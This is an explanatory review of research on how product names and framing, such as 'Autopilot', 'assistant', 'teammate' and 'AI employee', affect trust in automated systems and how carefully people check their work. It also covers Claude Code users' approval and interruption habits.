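Owners have had much more time than participants in an experiment to learn about their cars. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, an IIHS study, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed 604 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist during 2021. They asked owners whether they felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without watching the road, which none of the three systems is designed for.

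If the name were the main influence, the owners' answers should roughly follow the impressions that the names made on Teoh's respondents. They do not:

| System | Thought hands-off driving safe after hearing the name (Teoh) | Owners comfortable not watching the road (Mueller and colleagues) | Allows hands-free driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% | Yes, under certain conditions |
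| Autopilot | 48% | 42% | No |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% | No |

The two surveys asked different questions, so only the systems' rankings can be compared. Super Cruise had the lowest figure of the three when people heard only its name, but the highest among owners. The obvious explanation is its hands-free design, because repeatedly driving with both hands off the wheel gives a much stronger impression of the car's independence than the word "Cruise" does. Most of these owners evidently did not think they needed to look ahead, even though a camera watches the driver.

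Owners' accounts of their own behaviour are consistent with this. Among Super Cruise users, 54% said they at least sometimes looked away from the road for more than a few seconds while the system was on, compared with 12% while it was off. The figures were 44% and 19% for Autopilot, and 22% and 10% for ProPILOT Assist. So Super Cruise owners were not especially inattentive when they drove without the system. Nobody checked these reports against the owners' actual driving, though.

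Neither Autopilot nor ProPILOT Assist is designed for hands-free driving, so that cannot explain the gap between them. The name could matter most in this comparison, because "Autopilot" also made the stronger impression in Teoh's survey. But the two systems also respond differently when the driver steers. ProPILOT Assist keeps helping while the driver steers within the lane, which encourages people to take part. Autopilot's steering switches off if the driver turns the wheel with more than a little force, so drivers may learn not to steer while it is on. Mueller and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the gap, but they could not test it.

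Bad experiences do not explain the gap either. Forty-eight percent of Autopilot users said their car had done something unexpected that forced them to intervene suddenly, compared with 23% of ProPILOT Assist users. If surprises like these were enough to make drivers cautious, Autopilot users should have been more careful.

The buyers differed too. About 61% of Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 51% of ProPILOT Assist users and 31% of Autopilot users. Tesla's customers tended to be keen on technology, while Nissan's cars appealed to a broader public. Autopilot users were also more likely than ProPILOT Assist users to take their hands off the wheel for a few seconds when the system was off (20% versus 9%), which suggests they were more willing to take risks in any car. Nine in ten Super Cruise users answered the survey by telephone, while two-thirds of Autopilot users answered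 online, where people may find it easier to admit to bad habits.

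## Do words such as agent, assistant and copilot change trust in AI software?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see the same AI software called an agent, a copilot or an autopilot and then measured how closely they supervised it. Some related studies changed a single word but only asked people what they would do, while others recorded behaviour but changed a whole video or style of writing. An experiment in which managers reviewed identical work from an "AI tool" or an "AI employee" comes closer, but it did not test the words that software companies use most.

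Most systems in these studies also only answered questions or gave advice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes delegating a whole task from taking advice, because the system may also plan and carry out actions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email or changes a file. The user then has to judge both whether the agent should have acted and whether it did the job correctly. Someone who is good at spotting a chatbot's false statements may not think to ask why an agent opened a particular folder.

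### Would people rather use an assistant or a manager?

The studies closest to a test of product names concern the job titles that companies give AI systems, which they can choose quite freely. In *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?*, Yanit (2025) points out that the therapy chatbot Wysa is called a "coach" and JoBot a "psychologist", though their functions are nearly identical. Yanit examined whether the modest title "assistant" makes people more eager to use a system, as companies seem to assume.

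In each of three experiments, about 300 people read a short description of a conversational AI and rated how willing they would be to use it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The two versions of each description differed only in the AI's title. For example, one version called Nina "your everyday AI-based task assistant", while the other used "task manager". Both groups saw the same screenshot from Microsoft Copilot. In a pretest, another 313 people had rated how critical each task was, meaning how personal it was and how much could go wrong.

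| Task | How critical (1–7) | Willingness to use an "assistant" | Willingness to use the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling everyday work tasks | 4.54 | 5.14 | 5.46 ("task manager") |
| Tutoring | 4.98 | 5.22 | 5.54 ("teacher") |
| Improving a credit score | 5.44 | 5.02 | 4.63 ("credit analyst") |

"Assistant" did worse for the two less critical tasks and better for the most critical one. In each experiment, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% or 4% of the time. The effects were small. Assuming normally distributed ratings, a randomly chosen person from the "task manager" group would be more willing than a randomly chosen person from the "task assistant" group about 57% of the time.

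Yanit argues that a higher title normally makes an AI seem more human-like and therefore more competent, but that when a mistake could have serious consequences, people want a helper and resent a machine that seems to outrank them. The ratings fit this explanation, because "credit analyst" seemed less human-like than "credit assistant", while "manager" and "teacher" seemed more human-like than the matching assistant titles.

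But the task and the title changed together, so the reversal could be due to either. Yanit's abstract lists "analyst" among the titles that do better when a task is not highly critical, but the only experiment that used "analyst" was the one about credit, where that title did worse. People may dislike the idea of a credit analyst, who helps a bank decide whether to give them a loan. "Analyst" also raised the AI's perceived rank by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for "manager". And the most and least critical tasks in the table differed by less than one point in criticality. Testing the same pair of titles on several tasks would show whether the stakes reverse the effect.

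Willingness to use a system is weak evidence of how someone would supervise it. Yanit's scale included the statement "I would be willing to at least try this AI", and a person who agrees might well plan to check everything it does. Participants in the experiments never used the AI, so they had nothing to check. The questions closest to supervision asked whether people thought they could control or manage the AI, and the titles had no significant direct effect on the answers in any of the three experiments. Calling software a manager may make it slightly more attractive without making people feel less in charge of it.

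### Tools, teammates and companions

Other researchers have changed how people see AI in general and then asked about trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), 470 US adults without specialist knowledge watched one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. The "machine" video explained how a language model produces text by predicting the next word. The "tool" video showed uses such as summarizing. The "companion" video suggested that a model could be a social partner.

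Afterwards, participants rated how fully language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The average rating was 2.76 out of 7 in the companion group and 2.40 in the others. The companion group also thought of the models as more human-like. Yet it reported the least trust in their results, at 4.31 out of 7, while the tool group reported the most, at 4.77. This doesn't fit well with the common worry that human-like descriptions lead directly to excessive trust.

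The tool video also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39, against 4.70 with no video). The word "tool" may have had little to do with this, because the video gave practical guidance on everyday tasks, which could raise confidence by itself.

In an experiment by Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta, published in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*, 778 people worked in real time with a commercial language model, which the researchers presented as either a tool or a teammate. People trusted the "teammate" more and expressed more positive sentiment when talking to it. Their earlier experience with AI also predicted what they thought of the model.

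These results need not conflict, because "teammate" suggests that the system will do its share of a job, which is a reason to rely on its work, while "companion" suggests emotional closeness, which has little to do with whether an answer is right. The comparison with "teammate" is more relevant to companies that sell AI agents, and it suggests that presentation can raise trust during real use. Whether the extra trust was well calibrated depends on the model's error rate.

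Stronger claims about a system can also affect how people experience it. In an earlier experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told some users of a chatbot that it was caring, others that it had no motives and others that it was manipulative, although all of them used the same chatbot. Users who believed that it cared found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. However, a statement about motives is much more explicit than a name such as "assistant", and companies rarely warn users that a commercial product is manipulative.

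*From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), another earlier study, found no consistent effect from milder changes in wording. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two drones, and randomly chose which product in each pair to describe in human-like terms and which in plain technical terms. They then asked 954 people which product they would trust more. When the question was about using the product themselves, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the technical one 2,441 times (49%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

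The results varied somewhat between products. For personal assistants, which are the closest of the eight to AI agents, people chose the human-like description about 56% of the time. This preference appeared in both halves of the study, which used different kinds of human-like wording. But it was no longer significant when the researchers asked which assistant would give its users better output. For drones, people preferred the plain description in the first half and had no clear preference in the second. With so many products and types of wording, a few such differences would appear by chance, so the result for assistants is tentative.

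The respondents also had to pick one product from each pair even if they trusted neither. Many said they chose whichever would do less harm if it failed. For instance, one preferred an AI that transported goods to one that transported people. The product's function seems to have mattered more to these respondents than whether its description used words such as "know" or "decide".

The plain description of Cameron, an invented assistant that handled email, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". One respondent wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realizing that it was one. According to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), people were less keen to buy products such as smart televisions, and felt less emotional trust, when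 otherwise identical descriptions mentioned artificial intelligence. A company could therefore gain some trust by leaving out an accurate term, without exaggerating.

### When there is an answer to check

Chen and colleagues then tested whether their videos changed what people did. Nine months after the first study, 604 new participants watched one of the same videos or none, and answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong and half self-contradictory. One self-contradictory answer said people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving in the area.

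The companion video again led people to credit language models with more of a mind, but it did not make them rely on Theta more. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The quality of the answers had a much larger effect. People agreed with 85% of the consistent answers but only 62% of the self-contradictory ones. Those who had seen the machine video were the most sceptical, agreeing with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers. Knowing that a language model works by predicting words may help people take a contradiction seriously when they notice one. The video's result is the clearest sign in these studies that a description can affect how people handle a system's output. But the video was a short lesson in how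 the technology works, which a product name cannot provide.

It is also unclear whether the machine group supervised better, because half of the self-contradictory answers were correct and rejecting more of them does not necessarily reduce mistakes. Participants overall could not tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. Because the questions were deliberately too hard for most people to answer from memory, the experiment measured whether people accepted an answer, not whether they would verify it.

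In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 participants a way to verify what they read. Participants went through a prepared conversation with a chatbot about coffee and heart health, in which one of the chatbot's three replies contained a factual error. Each reply had two links to pages with accurate information. Participants earned a very small bonus for every true-or-false question they answered correctly afterwards.

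The chatbot's personas differed in their style of writing. The friendly version used emojis and jokes and told people that filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels", while the scientific version called it "less atherogenic". Style alone affected which role people associated with the chatbot. In a preliminary check, they matched the scientific version to the role of health expert in 28 of 42 cases, compared with 11 of 44 for the friendly one.

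The researchers expected a scientific, expert-sounding chatbot to discourage checking more than a friendly one. There was some sign of this, as people opened source pages more often with the friendly version. However, the persona alone did not predict how many different links they clicked, and it made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the chatbot, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted it. The effect also seemed to depend on the reader, since people who found health information hard to understand clicked more links with the scientific version, perhaps because they needed help to follow it.

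Even the result for source pages is fragile. Four people opened these pages more than 20 times each, so they made at least two-fifths of all the visits. The statistical model also estimated 18 quantities from only 57 people, so a few unusual participants could have changed the result considerably.

The low rate of checking is more striking than the difference between personas. Two-thirds of the participants (38 of 57) clicked no links. One said they were satisfied because the chatbot "also pasted source links", but had not looked at them. Another said the whole point of using a chatbot was to get information in one place. A change of tone or title may not be enough to make opening sources seem worthwhile to people who use a chatbot to avoid doing so.

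### Why the results point in different directions

The findings are easier to compare when they are sorted by what the researchers measured:

| Kind of evidence | Wording made a difference | Wording made no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| What people believe and how much they trust | The companion video made models seem to have more of a mind (Chen and colleagues); "teammate" raised trust compared with "tool" (Flathmann and colleagues) | Human-like descriptions overall (Inie and colleagues); friendly or scientific style (Degachi and colleagues) |
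| What people say they would do | Job titles changed willingness to use an AI, in different directions for different tasks (Yanit); "artificial intelligence" reduced willingness to buy (Washington State University) | None of these studies |
| What people do with an answer | The machine video reduced agreement with self-contradictory answers (Chen and colleagues); the friendly style increased visits to source pages (Degachi and colleagues) | Overall agreement (Chen and colleagues); agreement and correct answers (Degachi and colleagues) |
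| How many of an agent's errors people catch | Not tested | Not tested |

Wording affects what people think and say more reliably than what they do. This is unsurprising, because trust and trusting behaviour are distinct, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues stress in a review of research on trust in AI. People can also trust a system in one respect but not in another. Chen and colleagues asked about trust in a model's results, while the study of smart televisions measured emotional trust, so opposite results from the two studies would not contradict each other.

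Each word's effect also depends on the word it is compared with. "Assistant" did worse than "teacher" but better than "credit analyst", and "tool" did better than "companion" but worse than "teammate". This makes it risky to guess the effect of "copilot" from these results. The word suggests shared work, as "teammate" does, but also a junior rank, as "assistant" does. The experiments don't show which association would be stronger, or whether people who use a product called Copilot every day still think about the word's meaning.

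People may be influenced more by what they can see for themselves than by the description. In Chen and colleagues' second study, agreement with Theta varied by only about two percentage points between the four groups, but self-contradiction lowered it by 23 points. Participants had about a hundred words to read and could judge them directly. When an AI agent changes dozens of files and reports that it has finished, its work is harder to judge, so its name might have more influence. This is plausible but untested, and the name could instead have less influence if people become more careful when they cannot follow the work.

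Some of the null results are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. With about 28 people in each group, Degachi and colleagues could reliably detect only differences around three times as large as the ones Yanit found for "manager" and "teacher". Chen and colleagues had far more participants, but the margin of error for each group's rate of agreement was still about five percentage points either way. Both studies could have missed a name that made people accept a few more wrong answers in every hundred, which would add up to many errors over millions of users.

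A small change in belief should also affect the behaviour only of people who were already close to giving up checking the AI's work, so an experiment that averages over all participants could easily miss the effect.

The length of exposure matters too, and longer exposure could either strengthen or weaken the effect of the wording. In all these experiments, participants encountered the wording once and then used the system for minutes at most. Chen and colleagues did not investigate how long a video's effect lasts or whether repeated messages strengthen it. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, they found that those who had already worked through the questions with Theta rated language models lower on capacities such as thinking and remembering than those who had not. Answering eight questions with an unreliable system apparently weakened the video's message.

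## Do people check work less carefully when it comes from an "AI employee"?

On average, they do not. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three groups of managers identical documents with planted errors. They told one group that an AI tool had drafted the documents, another that an "AI employee" had, and the third that a human employee had. All three groups caught about the same share of the errors. But managers whose own companies list AI agents on organizational charts caught fewer errors when told that an AI employee had drafted the documents. Most press coverage has been about this smaller group.

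Unlike the studies of job titles and chatbot personas, this experiment counted the errors people caught.

### AI agents as members of staff

Some companies give an AI agent a position in the organization as well as a product name. In July 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would be the first to give AI workers official employee records, according to Every's *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart*. Lattice planned to train these workers, set them goals and manage them like people. It dropped part of the plan after a public backlash (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*).

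Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, came across the practice at a conference, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). Two human resources (HR) executives there said that treating agents like employees raised productivity and put their companies at the cutting edge. Wiles then studied the practice with three researchers from the consulting firm BCG. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that leaders also hope it will make AI feel less foreign to workers, or show investors and customers how ambitious the company is.

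Wiles and colleagues call an agent an "AI employee" when an organization has given it a standing role, such as a defined set of tasks or some authority to act. It may run the same software as an agent that a person operates directly. In their invented example, an agent named Heath Ledger matches invoices to purchase orders, asks for missing documents and schedules payments in a finance department. A human manager must approve each payment before the money leaves, so the manager still has to supervise the agent, whatever the company calls it.

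In January 2026 the researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives who worked in HR or finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on organizational or workflow charts. The share of all companies that do this could be much lower, because these are percentages of managers, a research firm recruited them from its network of experts, and the practice was more common in very large companies.

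### The same drafts from three authors

About a week later, the managers received five documents to review, either job descriptions or budgets, depending on their field. They had 20 minutes to mark errors in as many as they could. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three descriptions of the documents' author: an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee named ALEX-3 that reported to the manager, or a human employee named Alex who also reported to the manager. The final analysis included 813 managers, with 261 to 278 in each group.

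The researchers scored each review in two ways. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. Someone who flags every line has perfect recall but poor precision. The main score, called F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value for either part pulls it down.

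The AI tool group caught 41% of the planted errors, and the other two groups were within half a percentage point. The margin of error on the comparison between the AI employee and AI tool groups was about four points, so the AI employee description is unlikely to have reduced the number of errors caught by more than about a tenth on average. It also didn't significantly change how often managers asked for another reviewer, how confident they felt about signing off, or how much authority they would give an AI system.

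One reason the description had no average effect may be that some managers paid little attention to it. When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 76% of the tool group and about 89% of the AI employee group answered correctly. Every group missed more than half of the errors, which suggests that the task or the time limit mattered far more than how the drafter was described.

Managers who read about ALEX-3 were no keener to adopt AI than the tool group, even though leaders hope a job title will encourage adoption. However, 89% of the tool group was already keen, which left little room for an increase. The ALEX-3 group was more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee (about 69%, against 58%). A job title may therefore make people more comfortable supervising an agent without making them better at it.

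### Managers whose companies list agents on charts

The researchers had asked about organizational charts in the first survey, before anybody saw a description of the author, so the descriptions could not have influenced the answers. Among managers who said their company lists AI agents, the results were quite different from the average:

| Outcome | AI tool group | Change with "AI employee" | Change with "human employee" |
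|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (F1) | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Share of planted errors caught | 37% | −7 points | +5 points |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | Down to zero |

Relative to the tool group, the drop in F1 is 16% and the rise in requests for review is 44%. Among managers whose companies do not list agents, accuracy was slightly higher and requests for review were slightly lower with the AI employee than with the tool, but chance could easily explain both differences.

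The researchers measured requests for another review in two versions. In the first, asking carried no penalty, and nearly everybody asked. In the second, managers who asked gained three tickets towards a reward if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had caught more. The table uses the second version because it shows who thought another review was needed.

These figures come from a small number of managers. If 23% of the final sample worked at companies with agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each description. The effect of the AI employee description on F1 differed by 8.4 points between this subgroup and the other managers, with a margin of error of nearly eight points. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the estimate.

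### 16%, 17% or 18% fewer errors?

Accounts of the experiment give different figures for the same subgroup, and some leave the subgroup out. The March 2026 draft and the April abstract for MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) both give 16%. In May, BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarized the researchers' Harvard Business Review article and gave 18%. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports 16% from a July version of the paper. The newest version gives 17%, according to Heil (2026), in an essay also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*.

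The choice of measure probably explains most of the disagreement. The 16% in the March draft is the fall in F1, which also depends on false alarms. The share of errors caught fell from 37% to 30%, a drop of about 19%, and small changes to the analysis could turn that into 17% or 18%. All of these figures correspond to a loss of about seven percentage points, so the differences between them matter little in practice.

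Leaving out the subgroup is a more serious mistake. The effect appeared only at companies that already had AI employees, as HRD and Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, both explain. BCG's summary gives the 18% as a result for a study of more than 1,200 managers, and O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, writes that "people" caught 18% fewer errors. A reader would conclude that the "AI employee" title makes the typical manager careless, which the experiment did not find.

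Rogelberg also writes that participants who reviewed an AI employee's work reported 7% more concern about losing their jobs and 10% less trust in how their companies would use AI. In the March draft, findings like these come from the survey, where managers worried more about their jobs if their leaders presented AI as a teammate. These leaders may also be cutting staff, so the survey cannot show that the wording caused the worry. In the experiment, describing the AI as an employee had no significant effect on concern about jobs.

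### Whose mistake is it?

Wiles, quoted in HRD, explains the subgroup's behaviour by comparing it to how people treat spreadsheet errors. People who find an error in a spreadsheet usually think they made it themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve made it. Similarly, a manager who uses an AI tool may feel like the author of the draft and check it before signing, while a manager who receives the draft from an employee may feel that the employee should have got it right.

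This way of thinking works reasonably well with people, because a company can retrain, discipline or dismiss someone whose work is poor. None of that applies to an AI system. Wiles and colleagues describe the resulting "accountability wedge", in which managers feel that the AI is responsible but only people can face the consequences. One manager they interviewed said of AI mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports that another worked with an agent named Kevin, and when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

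If this is correct, a title can weaken supervision without making people overestimate the system's reliability, and a survey of trust in AI would not detect the effect. Managers in the subgroup were no more confident about signing off on ALEX-3's work than on the tool's, and were more eager to have somebody else look at it. Wiles told HRD that such managers don't necessarily think the work is good, but feel that "it's already not my job".

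In the human employee group, managers in the subgroup seem to have caught more errors in Alex's work than others did in the tool's, and they took more responsibility for it. This complicates the explanation that managers check less because a draft is somebody else's work, since they should then have checked Alex's drafts less carefully too. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee neither as a tool nor as a human subordinate. One possible reason is that managers are used to answering for the people who report to them, but not for software.

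There is less evidence for this conclusion than there appears to be. The researchers' comparison of the AI employee with the human employee is the main analysis with a different reference group, although they present it as a separate analysis. Its figures for the subgroup's distinctive response are identical to those in the main analysis, so it does not provide a second test.

It is also unclear whether managers felt less responsible before they checked less carefully, because they divided up the responsibility after finishing the review. A manager who had read the documents quickly and suspected that errors remained might have blamed ALEX-3 to excuse a poor review. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell some managers in advance that they alone will be held responsible for any errors, and see whether the effect of the title disappears.

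### Did the researchers plan to look at this subgroup?

When an experiment has no overall effect, researchers can usually find some group in which there seems to be one, so many publish their plans beforehand. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates from just before the experiment and lists error detection, requests for review and confidence among the main outcomes. The planned sample was about 790, close to the final 813.

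However, the public text does not mention comparing companies with and without agents on their charts, and it does not list responsibility for errors as an outcome. A fuller analysis plan might include either, but it is not public. The public text names three characteristics that the researchers balanced between the groups: field of work, how often managers review other people's work, and how often they use AI. Heil writes that the comparison by charts was not the primary one the researchers had registered, and that some of the estimates are noisy.

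The result for errors also depends on how the researchers analysed a small subgroup. To gain precision, they assumed that having a human author instead of a tool makes the same difference in both kinds of company. But managers in the subgroup seem to have done better with human work, which raises the standard used to judge the AI employee. An approximate calculation from the published estimates, assuming groups of equal size and make-up, compares the AI employee with the AI tool alone. In this comparison, F1 drops by about 6 points instead of 7, with a margin of error of about 8, so the drop is no longer statistically significant. Requests for review still rise by about 20 points, with a margin of error of about 18.

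The experiment gives better evidence that these managers passed work on than that they missed more errors. The researchers' assumption may still be right, and it is a reasonable way to use limited data.

### What else is different about these companies?

Wiles and colleagues argue that the title "AI employee" changed behaviour only where managers had reason to take it seriously. It may sound like a marketing phrase to managers who have never seen an agent on an org chart, but those whose companies already have AI employees know it as an arrangement with its own habits.

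But companies did not adopt these charts at random, and the managers who worked there differed from the others in several ways:

| Characteristic | Agents on charts | No agents on charts |
|---|---|---|
| Company has more than 10,000 employees | 31% | 17% |
| Respondent is a manager, not a director or executive | 43% | 30% |
| Leaders present AI as a teammate | 51% | 24% |
| Direct manager encourages AI use | 71% | 53% |
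| Respondent uses generative AI at least weekly | 85% | 77% |
| Respondent claims to review AI content more thoroughly | 66% | 59% |

The researchers checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry could explain the result. None produced the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the charts are just a proxy for a company being large or keen on technology. The researchers do not report a similar check for seniority or for encouragement from a direct manager. Seniority could affect requests for review, since lower-level managers have more people above them and may be more used to passing work up.

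Another possibility is that managers at these companies learned from experience with real agents. If those agents usually do good work, the managers may have found that close checking is rarely worth the effort. They would then have applied a sensible habit in an experiment where the drafts were full of errors. This explanation fits less well with their extra requests for review, because managers who trust an agent's work have little reason to want a second opinion.

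The last row of the table is a reason not to rely on managers' own accounts of how carefully they review AI content. Managers at companies with agents on their org charts were more likely to say they review it more thoroughly, but in the experiment they caught fewer errors in the tool's drafts than other managers did (37% versus 42%).

### Was it the name or the reporting line?

Wiles and colleagues changed only the description of the author, but the descriptions differed in several ways at once. This is how the introduction described each author to finance managers:

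| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the budgets | "you used an AI tool" | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time in use or on the team | Recently started | 6 months | 6 months |
| Reports to the manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| On the department's chart | No | Yes | Yes |
| Background | None | None | Recent hire from a similar job elsewhere |

Any of these details could have affected how closely managers checked. Six months on the team suggests that ALEX-3 has done the job acceptably, whereas a tool the manager has just started using deserves more suspicion. Managers would therefore have a reason to check ALEX-3's work less even if both descriptions used the word "tool". Calling Alex a recent hire may also have led managers to check Alex's drafts more closely, which would exaggerate the contrast between the human and the AI employee.

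Who was said to have done the drafting may matter most. The tool group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with help from software, while the others read that someone or something else had. That is close to the explanation Wiles proposes, but it isn't the effect of a name. A company could call its agent ALEX-3 and still tell managers that the drafts are their own work.

As in the AutonoDrive experiment, the name changed along with much else. This matters little for a company deciding whether to put an agent on its org chart, since it would probably introduce the name, reporting line and job description together. The experiment is a much weaker guide for a company choosing between "Copilot" and "Autopilot", because neither name implies that the software reports to the user or has been on their team for six months.

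The task also resembled only part of supervising an agent. Managers read finished documents and marked errors, as they might with a colleague's draft. They did not have to watch an agent work, approve a risky action or stop one in time.

### Can a second reviewer make up for the first?

The managers who caught fewer of ALEX-3's errors also asked for another review more often, so the errors they missed might not have reached a customer. The experiment ended before any second review took place, so we don't know how many of those errors one would have caught.

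Suppose the drafts contain 100 errors. With the AI tool, managers in the subgroup caught 37 and missed 63, and half of them asked for another review. If those reviews catch 37% of the remaining errors in the drafts they cover, they add about 12, for a total of 49. With the AI employee, managers caught 30 and missed 70, but 72% asked for another review. At the same 37% rate, those reviews add about 19, also for a total of 49.

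By this estimate, the extra reviews would cancel out the weaker checking, but the company would pay for 22 more reviews per hundred managers. The estimate also assumes that the title doesn't affect the second reviewer. If that person also sees the draft as ALEX-3's responsibility and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total drops to about 45. Heil reports that the newest version of the paper compares this to hot potato, the children's game in which each player hurries to pass the potato on.

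Managers were better at deciding whether to ask for another review when the work came from the AI employee. Asking was the right choice if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and their decision matched their performance about 68% of the time, compared with roughly 51% with the tool. Part of this improvement is automatic, however, because managers who catch fewer errors and ask for help more often will more often be right to ask, even if they have no idea how well they did.

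In an office, asking for another review also has a benefit that the wager left out. It "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone", according to a passage Heil quotes from the newest version. A manager may ask mainly for this protection, but Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Rogelberg that this means "creating more work for somebody else in the organization".

Wiles advises making one person responsible for each agent and saying so before anything goes wrong. Many companies may not have done this. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible for AI's failures. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, which seems to contradict the BCG researchers, but it also recommends explicit accountability and human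 responsibility for oversight. Kropp, in turn, told Rogelberg that companies may put AI on their org charts if they manage the effect on their staff. Both sides therefore want a named person to answer for the agent's work. Wiles and colleagues did not test whether naming that person makes managers catch more errors.

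## How much do settings and experience matter compared with names?

People who use an agent every day can change its settings, and they learn from experience how often it goes wrong. Both the settings and the experience could affect how closely they supervise it, whatever its name. Claude Code is a useful case because its name stayed the same while its users gained experience and Anthropic changed the default setting.

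### Does auto-approve mean less supervision?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the program asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic explains both increases as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A programmer who no longer approves each command may still watch them run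 and stop the agent if it opens the wrong database.

The shift to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If the interruption rate in each mode stayed fixed and only the mix of sessions changed with experience, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others to produce the rise from 5% to 9%. Anthropic suggests another reason, which is that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

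Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of supervision. In about a third of them, people gave the agent missing technical context or corrected it. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% people had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Those users may have been neglecting supervision, or the agent may have been doing well. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

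The most experienced users were also unusual. The analysis of auto-approve included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have been keener on automation from the start, and people who disliked working this way may have given up long before reaching that point.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic about people who supervise agents for a long time. They argue that people who stop taking an active part lose track of what the system is doing and become worse at stepping in when it matters. Their position paper has no new measurements, but it cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed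 its tests. Their argument is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because people could interrupt more often and still miss more of the errors that call for an interruption. Nobody has counted the errors that Claude Code's users miss.

Users' knowledge of the task matters, as does their experience with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. An AI model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions, and an expert's about 12. Expert sessions were also more than twice as likely to end in success verified by evidence such as passing tests. So users who let the agent do more at a time tended to get better results. However, the model judged expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so users who supervised well were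 more likely to count as experts.

### What does it mean to approve 97% of prompts?

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses an AI reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it. The main reason given in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suggests that many users click "approve" by reflex.

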